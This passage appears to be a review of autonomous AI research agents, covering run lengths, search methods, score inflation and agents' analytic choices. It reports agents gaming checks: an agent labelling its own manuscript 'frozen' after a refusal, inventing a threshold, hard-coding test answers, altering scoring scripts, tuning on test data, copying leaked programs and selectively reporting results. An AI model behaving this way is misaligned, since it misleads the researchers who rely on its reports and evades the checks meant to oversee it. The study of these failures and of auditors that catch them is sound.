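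Kosmos can run for up to 12 hours. On average, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers per run. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that this equals about four months of an expert's work, assuming 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. Scientists who worked with the system estimated about six months. Neither estimate measures whether the work was correct.

To check accuracy, the team asked experts to test 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or paper that Kosmos had cited. The experts found 79.4% accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature, and 57.9% for statements that interpreted or combined the two. The last figure is only a rough guide because, judging from the percentages, it is based on just 19 statements.

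In one of the example runs, a correct analysis led to an overconfident interpretation. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, and its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals almost exactly matched those of an earlier human analysis. It then concluded that the brain was recycling certain molecules and ruled out that the brain was making new ones. The data showed only the amounts present at one moment, so Kosmos couldn't determine from them how the molecules had formed. A store can keep both the measurement and the interpretation, but it must distinguish between them for later cycles.

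### Records that hide a problem

Wang and colleagues ran 35 numbered research campaigns while developing AFS. They report three recurring ways in which a capable model in an ordinary harness produced untrustworthy science:

- **The agent reported that it had finished when it had not.** In one campaign, the software refused to mark a manuscript as final because a reviewer agent had asked for revisions. The agent saved the manuscript again with a "frozen" label that it had added itself, and noted in the record that it had done so because of the refusal.
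- **The agent invented something to satisfy a check.** The software required a numerical threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the agent made up a rule about gaps of 20 and 30 years.
- **The software used a number in place of judgement.** A check stopped any run whose paper cited fewer than five claims. An agent could pass by scattering five citations through the text, while a short paper with three good ones failed.

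AFS is designed to prevent such records. It rejects any attempt to add the "frozen" label by hand, and it won't start an experiment until the agent has locked its plan. But strict checks can also reject honest work. One agent reported meeting 11 of the 12 conditions in its plan, but it had put a question number before each condition's name. AFS looked for exact matches, so it counted none of them. Nobody noticed until AFS refused to start the paper. It now gives agents the exact names in advance.

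The platform's first memory system failed because its contents were hardly used. Agents submitted lessons for later runs to an approval queue, where 47% of the 800 proposals never got a decision. When the software started agents in the ordinary way, only one type received any memories. The current version stores lessons in a single file, along with the evidence for each and the tools it applies to. The harness automatically gives an agent the lessons that match its task. It also works out the project's current status from the records at the start of each run, because a stored status could go out of date.

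Locked plans are most useful when someone compares them with the results. In an unattended overnight project, AFS estimated the temperature at which a simple model of a magnet loses its magnetisation, a value that physicists know exactly. The plan specified a weighted fit and required the estimate to be within two standard errors of the exact value. The weighted estimate was 2.8 standard errors away, but the first draft reported success using an unweighted estimate. Four rounds of automated review missed the switch, but a person caught it. AFS then changed its conclusion because the locked plan had specified the weighted fit.

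These precautions take time. In a later, smaller version of the magnet study, AFS spent about 44% of its 131 minutes on securing evidence, review, writing and coordination. Wang and colleagues have not compared AFS with an ordinary coding agent, so they cannot say how much its design improves the results. All the runs with a recorded model used the DeepSeek V4 family, and stronger models may need some of the checks less often.

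### How long agents can work unsupervised

The longest reported runs now last for days, though people still do some of the work:

| Project | Length | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos (Mitchener and colleagues) | Up to 12 hours | Supplied the data and the objective |
| The Agentic Researcher (Zimmer and colleagues) | Over 20 hours | Supplied the research plan |
| Athanor (Zhou and colleagues) | 104 hours | Replaced lost servers and explained the team rule |
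| Architecture study (Safdar and Saadeldin) | About 10 weeks | Changed the instructions between phases and monitored the agent for one to two hours a day in active periods |

Running time is a poor measure of an agent's ability because agents spend so much of it waiting. Athanor's agents were each active for about nine of the 104 hours.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of tasks instead. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model is expected to complete with a given probability. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert 12 hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

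Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66). METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long those tasks take humans. In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours.

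Models have already passed that forecast. METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

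The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

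Progress is slower on work that requires judgement. METR's new tests included designing evaluations of AI models, and its staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Athanor and the architecture study avoided much of this difficulty because software could score every new model and show the agents whether it was better than the last.

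## How repeated experiments widen the search

If software can score every attempt, an agent doesn't have to know in advance which idea will work. It can try hundreds, keep the ones that score well and build on them, so more computing time lets it search more widely. This works only if scoring is quick and the score measures what the researcher cares about.

*Beyond AI as Assistants* (Xu and Borrett, 2026) describes two systems for cosmology, one with a score and one without. CMBEvolve rewrites a program that picks out unusual maps of the universe's matter, and the program's score rose during the search. CosmoEvolve received public maps from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and no set goal. It compared maps made at different frequencies and marked reference cut-offs at multipoles of 1,200 and 1,500 (a higher multipole means finer detail). The telescope team's far more thorough analysis supports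 using data up to about 5,000. Xu and Borrett urge caution about CosmoEvolve's results, and without a score the system could not measure how crude its analysis was.

### Keeping or discarding one change at a time

The agent in the architecture study kept a change if accuracy improved and otherwise undid it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, popularised this method in 2026 under the name autoresearch. His agent edits a single script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model, and each experiment takes five minutes on one GPU. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, give their agents these rules:

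1. Try one idea, by editing the solution file.
2. Commit the change before testing it.
3. Run the fixed scoring script and log the result.
4. Keep the change if the score improves. Otherwise, restore the previous version.
5. Stop when the budget runs out or when about 15 experiments have brought no improvement.

Most changes that research agents try fail. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 1,197 trials on three model-training tasks, and the agents kept 45 changes, fewer than 4%. The failures were still useful because each agent saw a record of earlier trials, including crashes and runs that exceeded the time limit. On one task, ten specialist agents with this record cut the model's prediction error by 0.73% in 200 trials and found 16 improvements. In a control run without the record, the agents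 cut the error by 0.33% and found three improvements. A single generalist agent cut it by 0.52%, but completed only about two trials an hour, compared with 18 for the ten specialists. Ning and colleagues ran each setup only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The record also let one agent build on another's work. An agent responsible for speed replaced a training script's slow method of computing attention. This freed time in the fixed budget, which later agents used to train the model on more text. Both steps and the other improvements relied on known techniques.

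Keep-or-discard never goes back to an earlier version, which probably slowed progress in the architecture study.

### Tree search over programs

A tree search keeps every version available. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which starts with one program and repeats the following steps:

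1. Choose a program from anywhere in the tree.
2. Give the language model that program and its score, and ask for a better version.
3. Run the new program in a sandbox and score it.
4. Add it to the tree as a child of the program it came from.
5. Add one visit to the count of each of its ancestors.

At the end, ERA returns the program with the highest score. The language model writes the programs, but a formula decides which one it works on next. ERA picks the program u with the highest value of

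R(u) + c × (1/|T|) × √N / (1 + V(u))

R(u) is the program's rank score, which is higher for better programs. With ranks, the same formula works for tasks with very different units. V(u) counts the program and all its descendants, N is the sum of these counts over the whole tree, and |T| is the number of programs in the tree. The constant c sets how strongly ERA favours programs it has rarely extended. Google's team tuned c on 16 data-science competitions and found that a value of 1 worked well.

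The factor 1/|T| is called a flat prior. The formula comes from game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, in which a neural network estimates in advance how promising each move is. ERA makes no such estimate, so it gives every program the same share. This share shrinks as the tree grows, which usually gives the rankings more weight.

Suppose the tree contains 100 programs, N is 900, and rank scores run from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. The best program has 58 descendants, so V = 59 and its second term is 0.01 × 30 / 60 = 0.005. Its total is 1.005. The tenth-best program has a rank score of 0.909 and no descendants, so V = 1 and its second term is 0.01 × 30 / 2 = 0.15. Its total is 1.059. ERA therefore extends the tenth-best program, whereas a greedy search would have made a 59th attempt to improve the best one.

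One of ERA's tasks was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories, removing technical differences while preserving biological ones. ERA searched for programs using one dataset, and Aygün and colleagues then tested the winning programs on six others from a public benchmark. Of 87 methods, 40 beat every published method on the leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the top published method, largely because it combined two existing methods, applying one's correction before the other's matching step.

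ERA also forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Its average error over the 2024–25 season was 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates. The test was retrospective and used data as of May 2025, which may include corrections that the original forecasters didn't have.

A simpler way to use more computing time is to ask the model for 1,000 independent programs and take the best. Aygün and colleagues compared this with ERA searches of 128 programs, using five language models on two tasks. ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was GPT-5 on the cell data, where independent programs did slightly better. Search is less useful for a model that often succeeds on the first attempt. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error on a flu-forecasting task was 92 for independent programs and 73 for ERA. With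 Claude Sonnet 4.6, ERA's gains were no larger than the usual variation between runs.

The scores in each of ERA's trees level off after 300 to 1,000 programs. Stopping early can miss major improvements, since the step that made the best cell-data method so good appeared at attempt 429. But once a tree has levelled off, a new idea is likely to help more than another thousand variations. Aygün and colleagues took 11 methods for the cell data, had a language model compare every pair, and started a new search from each of the 55 comparisons. In 24 cases, the combined method beat both of the methods it came from.

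### What extra attempts buy

Whether more experiments help depends on what kinds of changes the agent will try. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared autoresearch with a team of agents at training a small language model. The score was bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Both systems started from a version the team had already improved to 0.9777 and had the same list of failed ideas.

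Autoresearch ran 100 experiments and accepted no changes, while the team ran 93, accepted seven and reached 0.9730. Only six of the seven were actual changes, because one just corrected the starting version's score for noise. The total gain is nearly seven times the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same code, so it is unlikely to be luck. But each system had only one run, and the starting point was the team's own work. When both started from the original code, the team reached 0.9777 after 50 experiments and autoresearch reached 0.9790, a gap within the noise.

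The team's first improvement changed the order of two operations inside the attention calculation. Autoresearch never proposed this in its 100 attempts and instead kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. In the team, separate analyst agents propose pairs of experiments that must explore different directions. Normally at least one experiment in each pair must be bold, such as a change of at least 10% in the size of the model. Other agents criticise the proposals before the team runs them.

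These rules probably matter more than the number of agents. A team of two, with one analyst and one agent running experiments, also got from the original code to 0.9777, while a team of 14 reached only 0.9821. On a protein task, two agents clearly beat nine, but on a drug-safety task nine did best.

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a wider range of tasks, using 20 published benchmarks from 11 scientific fields. On each benchmark in this testbed, called Agent4Sci, an agent has 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve on the best published model. For every benchmark, at least one of the four agents tested succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, 10.4%. Most gains came from standard engineering, such as tuning the learning rate or using a larger network.

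Zhong and colleagues then repeated the Opus runs on six benchmarks. They also ran a version in which the agent could only tune the existing model's settings, using standard search algorithms.

| Benchmark | Improvement in four full runs | Tuning settings only |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT (changing objects in the sky) | −0.3% to 0.9% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (gene regulation) | 5.8% to 6.4% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.1% to 7.8% | 3.5% |
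| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 10.7% to 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 44.3% to 47.6% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 29.4%, 32.5%, 64.4%, 65.3% | 4.6% |

Tuning accounts for about half of the gain on two benchmarks and very little on the three with the largest gains. The rest of the gain isn't necessarily due to scientific insight. On Mars-Bench, for example, the agent replaced the image detector with a better standard one, and it made a similar change in every run.

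The PFDelta task is to predict voltages and power flows in an electrical grid, and the score measures how far the predictions violate the physical requirement that power must balance. In two of the four runs, the agent trained the model directly to reduce this violation, which it can calculate without knowing the right answer. Those runs gained about twice as much as the other two.

If one run finds an insight with probability p, then k independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

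1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5, at least one of four runs succeeds 94% of the time, using 384 GPU-hours in total in this case. But two successes in four runs give only a very rough estimate of p, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 93%. At 7%, the chance of at least one success in four runs falls to about a quarter. An insight that turns up in one run in 20 would take about 54 runs to reach 94%, and more runs won't help if the agent never proposes the idea.

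Instructions can raise p. Zhong and colleagues gave the agents skills that made them review the literature first, start with ambitious ideas and check every hour whether they were only adjusting settings. Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, with better results on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. Opus reached 91% on PFDelta, although one run is weak evidence on a benchmark where results vary so much. Most gains across the suite still came from engineering. An evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) also found competent engineering and little scientific progress.

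Comparisons between agents also need repeated runs. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used autoresearch to design statistical models that other agents can easily interpret. Runs by the same agent at the same level of reasoning effort differed about as much as runs by different agents, so a single run of each would not show which was better.

### Whether explicit hypotheses help

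Another way to improve an agent's ideas might be to make it work like a scientist. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested this by having an agent write a program to find the short DNA patterns that proteins attach to. In each attempt, the agent wrote down a hypothesis, predicted the score, changed the code, ran the test and explained any difference from its prediction. The resulting program scored 0.842 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. It was also 11 times faster than STREME.

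Smith then tested which parts of the method contributed to this result, running each version of the loop ten times with 15 scored attempts per run. The minimal version gave the agent only the problem, the scoring interface, a starting program and the agent's last attempt. Smith also asked the same model for independent programs without a loop.

| Method | Average score on the search data | Best program on held-out data |
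|---|---|---|
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| Best of 15 independent programs | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 0.877 |

The full method did worst on the search data and used about seven times as many tokens as 15 independent programs. The minimal loop had a large lead on the search data, but all three were practically equal on held-out data, so the full method's extra work did not produce a better program. The agents were also poor at predicting their results. Depending on the version, between 32% and 61% of scores fell within the range the agent had predicted, and most of the rest fell below it.

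Smith registered the study's design in advance and had expected the opposite result, which makes the finding more credible. But the study covers only one model, GLM-4.7, and one problem. Safdar and Saadeldin had the impression that their agent made worse decisions without its log template, which included a reason for each change. In Gao and colleagues' system, removing the analysts made the results worse on all four tasks tested. One possible explanation is that analysts and literature reviews change which ideas the agents try, whereas Smith's worksheets mostly made the agent explain an idea it would have tried anyway.

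### Why the best score is too high

Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a program, each with a true score of 80. Random variation gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured score will be about 81.25. The extra 1.25 points are luck, and if someone tested that version again, it would score 80 on average.

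The excess is about 0.8 points with ten versions and 1.6 with 1,000, so it grows slowly as the search widens. Usually some versions are better than others. If the true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 versions will score about 1.8 points above average, and about half of that lead is real. It still makes sense to pick the version with the highest score, but not to report that score as the program's quality. The same problem arises when an agent tries many statistical analyses of one dataset and reports the most striking result.

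In a keep-or-discard loop, a lucky score can also lead to real improvements being rejected, because the agent compares every later change with that score. Gao and colleagues therefore have their agents estimate the noise by running the same code with different random seeds. The agents accept any change that improves the score by more than two standard deviations. They rerun a change with a smaller improvement using a new seed, and accept it only if both runs beat the current best.

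Using a second seed reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a change has no effect and the current best has a fair score, a simple keep-or-discard rule accepts the change 50% of the time, and the rule with a second seed still accepts it about 26% of the time.

A new seed also can't correct for peculiarities of the data used in the search. In one of Smith's runs, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the agent's score on the search data was still improving. Testing the final program on held-out data accounts for both kinds of luck. The ERA results on cell data, which come from six new datasets, are therefore stronger evidence than Gao and colleagues' language-model scores, which come from the validation data the agents used throughout.

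### Agents that game the score

An agent can also improve its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Askarbekuly and colleagues found this while developing an app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran correctly. The app has to identify the verses a person recited from an imperfect transcript. They gave Claude Code and Codex 258 labelled recordings and a program that did nothing, and ran each agent three times. A lower score meant fewer errors, and the empty program scored 2.0.

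Claude Code's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007. All six runs arrived at the same general method, but Codex's programs also contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed directly into the code, while Claude Code's contained none. Most of these numbers were memorised answers for particular recordings and would be useless for a new user. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, and Codex continued for 16 to 30.

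For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test set and told the agents about it. They also removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorisation stopped, but because the researchers made all the changes at once, they cannot say which one stopped it. On the held-out recordings, Codex's average error in identifying and separating verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code, although Codex failed to reject one recording that was not a recitation. Codex's general method had already been good in the first study, but that study's scores couldn't show it. The best program made about a tenth as many errors as the team's hand-built software and has replaced it in the app.

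Zhong and colleagues saw worse behaviour in a pilot study that gave agents the original files of published benchmarks. In five of 12 tasks, an agent gamed the evaluation by reporting results for only the easier part of the test set, tuning its model on test data, changing the scoring script or typing in the final outputs. Some of the benchmarks lacked fixed data splits or a clear definition of the score, which left room for convenient choices as well as outright cheating.

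The researchers then cleaned up the benchmarks and divided the work among three agents. The first improves the model but never sees the test data. The second runs the submitted model on the test data with a fixed script. The third, the auditor, reads the trace and looks for cheating. It flagged none of the runs in the main study, and auditors built on two other companies' models agreed on the half of the runs they checked. All three auditors had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, but those cases were blatant, so this is weaker evidence that they would catch subtle ones.

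The scoring code also needs protection. In Ning and colleagues' speed task, software outside the agents' control times each run, so an agent cannot make its program report a false time. A program that is fast but not accurate enough fails, and the agent learns how far the accuracy fell short.

Agents that can see one another's work may copy it. In Smith's study, a temporary leak let two runs read the leaderboard, and both submitted exact copies of another run's winning program. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

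If a copied program exploits a flaw in the test, the exploit spreads with it. Isolating the runs would prevent this, but the agents would lose the shared record that helped so much in Ning and colleagues' trials. A reasonable compromise is to share only results that have passed an outside check.

*SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these safeguards. The researchers had agents look for ways to make Pi, a harness for coding agents, use fewer tokens without losing ability. The search began with 152 directions, each explored separately, and ended with four changes to the harness. One of them lets an agent edit a file and run a test in a single request. The researchers chose the measures and the acceptable loss of performance in advance, and the agents could not alter them. They froze the code of each finished candidate and tested it on EdgeBench, a benchmark not used in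 the search. They rejected any candidate that failed and did not let the agents repair it, because repeated repairs would have made the held-out test part of the search.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the four changes together cut costs by a third, while the average score fell from 44.8 to 42.0. This design still has a weakness, because the main comparison includes all 51 of EdgeBench's public tasks, and the researchers used 11 of them to decide whether to accept candidates. They also report a second version, with only one of the four changes, that scores 47.2. They chose it because it had the highest score on EdgeBench, so that score is probably too high for the same reason as the best score among 100 equal programs. A fair estimate would require new tasks.

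## How agents choose among many analyses of the same data

Software can score a forecast by comparing it with what happened, but most questions in medicine and the social sciences can't be checked this way. For example, researchers can use a dataset to estimate the effect of immigration on public support for the welfare state, but nobody knows the true effect to compare the estimate with. An agent that tries 100 analyses can therefore tell which result is most striking or best fits what it expected, but not which is closest to the truth.

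### Many defensible answers

A specification is one complete set of choices for analysing a dataset: variables, sample, controls and statistical model. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents survey data on immigration from 46 countries. The data include people's views on whether the government should provide each of six things, such as jobs and health care, along with six measures of immigration and five personal characteristics that an analyst can control for. Choosing one outcome, one immigration measure and any set of controls gives 6 × 6 × 2⁵ = 1,152 possible specifications, before the analyst picks countries, years and a model. Analyses that use the share of residents born abroad mostly find that immigration lowers support for welfare, while those that use the yearly flow of migrants tend to find the opposite.

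Researchers usually judge an estimate by its p-value, the probability of a result at least that far from zero if there were no effect. By convention, a result with p below 0.05 is called statistically significant. When there is no effect, one analysis in 20 will pass that threshold by luck, and 20 independent analyses have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Analyses of the same data overlap, which lowers that chance, but it stays well above 5%.

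Trying analyses until one is significant is called p-hacking. The same problem can arise without any intent to mislead. An analyst may run a single reasonable analysis but choose it after looking at the data, and would have chosen another if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

Many-analyst studies give several teams the same data and question, then compare their results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Such studies take a lot of labor. One in finance took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). Many-analyst studies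 also reveal little about the analyses each team tried and dropped, whereas an agent's trace records them.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health, and the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, they wrote two prompts that differed only in the belief they gave the agent. One immigration prompt described a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and thinks immigration undermines support for welfare. The other described a scientist who wants looser laws and thinks immigration may increase that support. Both prompts told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result.

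Twenty agents with each belief worked on each question, for a total of 160 agents. They ran in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten statistical models, read the results, explained what it would change and fitted ten more. After ten rounds, it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. The main results cover the 137 analyses that passed a review for serious errors.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same average estimates on all four questions. The gap between the two groups widened over the following rounds as they explored different kinds of analysis, and widened again when they picked their final model. On immigration it reached 0.020, so the groups differed by 2 percentage points in their average estimate of how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. The agents' gap was 72% as large as the 0.028 gap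 among 42 human teams with a stated view on immigration.

The agents' average Z-scores differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A Z-score is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant.

The traces show how two careful agents can diverge. Simple regressions gave an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent nearly the same small negative estimates. The first treated them as evidence that immigration reduces support. The second suspected that other differences between countries had distorted them, so it decided to compare each country with itself over time. This precaution is sensible, but an agent has less reason to take it when the first result supports its view. Pro-immigration agents also had about twice the odds of using migrant flows, the measure that favours their side.

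Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link with attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, because each side found chance patterns that fit its beliefs.

Reviewers passed most of these analyses. An AI reviewer built on another company's model passed 86% of the 160. In a sample of 40, three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged each analysis, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). Individually, the experts passed 69% on average and agreed with one another only modestly. All the reviewers worked from a summary about as detailed as a paper's methods section, so they could not have found mistakes in the code. The pass rates therefore show only that a reader of the published paper would usually have had no reason to object, not that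 the analyses were correct.

### Reporting one analysis out of twenty

Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A researcher could run 20 agents for about $34 and report only the most convenient result.

The immigration data give an idea of how much difference that would make. Miao and colleagues pooled the models that their agents had tried, added those of agents with no stated belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate, and about 2.5% had a Z-score above 2.9, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.004. If each of the 20 agents reported one of these models at random, the chance of at least one positive estimate would be 1 − 0.71²⁰, or 99.9%, and the chance of at least one Z-score above 2.9 would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. These chances would presumably be higher if the agents searched for a positive result.

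The published report would contain working code and real numbers, so a reader who checked them would not discover the selection without knowing about the other 19 runs.

Even a single agent may often report false positives if the request is loose. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A single analysis fixed in advance would be significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four was 98%.

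### Beliefs and instructions

Bertran and colleagues compared prompts that gave agents a belief with prompts that asked outright for a result. They used three datasets: the soccer data, an experiment on whether AI help changes how long programmers take, and American election surveys used to study television news and political views. Agents built on four language models each received one of five prompts, for a total of 4,946 runs. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate in every run and left the rest to the agent. An AI auditor then read each run's whole trace and rejected a third of the runs.

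| Prompt | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Maximise the support by any means and keep quiet about it | 57% |

Agents' conclusions changed only modestly when they were told the hypothesis was true or false, but changed a lot when they were asked to search for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the television question, and by 66 on the programming experiment, from the most sceptical prompt to the most insistent one. The auditor removed many of the worst analyses because it could see the search in the trace, but the analyses it passed still tended to support the requested answer.

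In a third experiment, reported in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the same immigration question, with 20 runs per prompt and newer models than Miao and colleagues had used. When the prompt described a researcher who opposes immigration, both agents changed their methods, but their average estimates stayed almost the same.

The researchers then told the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again stayed about the same, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Without that instruction, its plans often set a rule in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. When given the instruction, it wrote 12 of its 20 plans without a rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs found support. The instruction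 had little effect on Codex, whose supportive verdicts rose from three to five.

These results partly conflict. Miao and colleagues reminded the agents of their belief at the start of all ten rounds and made them choose from 100 models, which may have amplified a weak influence. The studies also used different AI models, and Gunsilius and colleagues report that the latest ones seem to resist this kind of persona. Nobody has varied these features one at a time. The danger from an explicit request is better established than that from a stated belief, though some agents resist even the request.

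### Disagreement with no belief in the prompt

Agents disagree even when nobody steers them toward a particular conclusion. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. The agents independently tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, such as whether trading volume had risen. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

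Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation between agents. Both answers can be right, since the number of shares traded can fall while their price rises. The question didn't specify which measure to use, and someone who read only one report would not learn that the other answer existed.

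A less visible choice, whether to keep the plus or minus sign of a correlation, also reversed a result. To measure how efficiently the market sets prices, many agents calculated the correlation between one price movement and the next. The typical change was −0.6% a year among agents that kept the sign and +1.6% among those that dropped it.

Gao and Xiao tried two ways to bring the agents' estimates closer together. First, each agent received written criticism and ratings from two AI reviewers and revised its report. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the range covered by the middle half of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. The revisions moved estimates away from the middle at least as often as towards it.

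Next, every agent saw the five top-rated reports. Where agents settled on the same kind of measure, the spread of their estimates shrank by 80% to 99%, but they were copying. When measuring volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. The two groups had given opposite answers, and it is hard to explain why most of each switched to the other's measure as a response to better arguments.

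Agreement between agents that share a model is also weak evidence, because it could reflect that model's tendency to choose a particular method. On market efficiency, 87% of the agents using Sonnet chose one family of measures and all of those using Opus chose another. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, whereas 58% of the human teams in the study that Gao and Xiao imitated calculated relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged the trend lines.

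### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Agents reduce the work of running each analysis, so researchers can also report the full range of results instead of a single one. Statisticians already called the practice of running every defensible specification "multiverse analysis", but listing and coding the specifications by hand took too much work for routine use.

Miao and colleagues turn the spread into a number, the m-value. It is the probability that a plausible analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how the result would vary with new data. An m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how the result would vary with another analysis. The usual version counts both directions:

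m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ the reported one) and (share with a result ≥ the reported one)

Agentic Bootstrap is their method for estimating it:

1. A language model writes prompts for simulated researchers with opposing beliefs and for one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents with each prompt analyse the data and log every specification they try.
3. Reviewing agents correct the analyses or reject those with serious errors.
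4. The reported claim is compared with all the analyses that remain.

Suppose a paper based on the earlier survey of sleep and blood pressure reports that blood pressure is 1.2 points lower for each extra hour of sleep, with p = 0.001. Agents produce 200 plausible analyses of the same survey. Five show a drop of 1.2 points or more, and the other 195 show a smaller drop or a rise. Doubling the smaller share, 5/200 = 0.025, gives m = 0.05. The low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce this result with this analysis, while the low m-value means that few other reasonable analyses would have produced one so strong. The estimate of m is rough because only five analyses are in the tail. Its standard error is about 0.02, or more if several of the five came from the same run.

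For the immigration question, the method used 60 runs and cost about $100. The middle 95% of the analyses had Z-scores from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The effect sizes of these analyses spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. A paper's confidence interval would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

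Miao and colleagues also calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. If the teams had picked at random from the agents' analyses, 5% of the human analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, and 40% of the statistically significant ones did. One team's estimate had a Z-score of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03.

They consider this pattern consistent with selective reporting, but it could also arise because people use methods that agents don't. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that never appeared in the agents' set, and an unusual method can put a result in the tail of the distribution without any selective reporting.

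### Who decides which analyses are plausible

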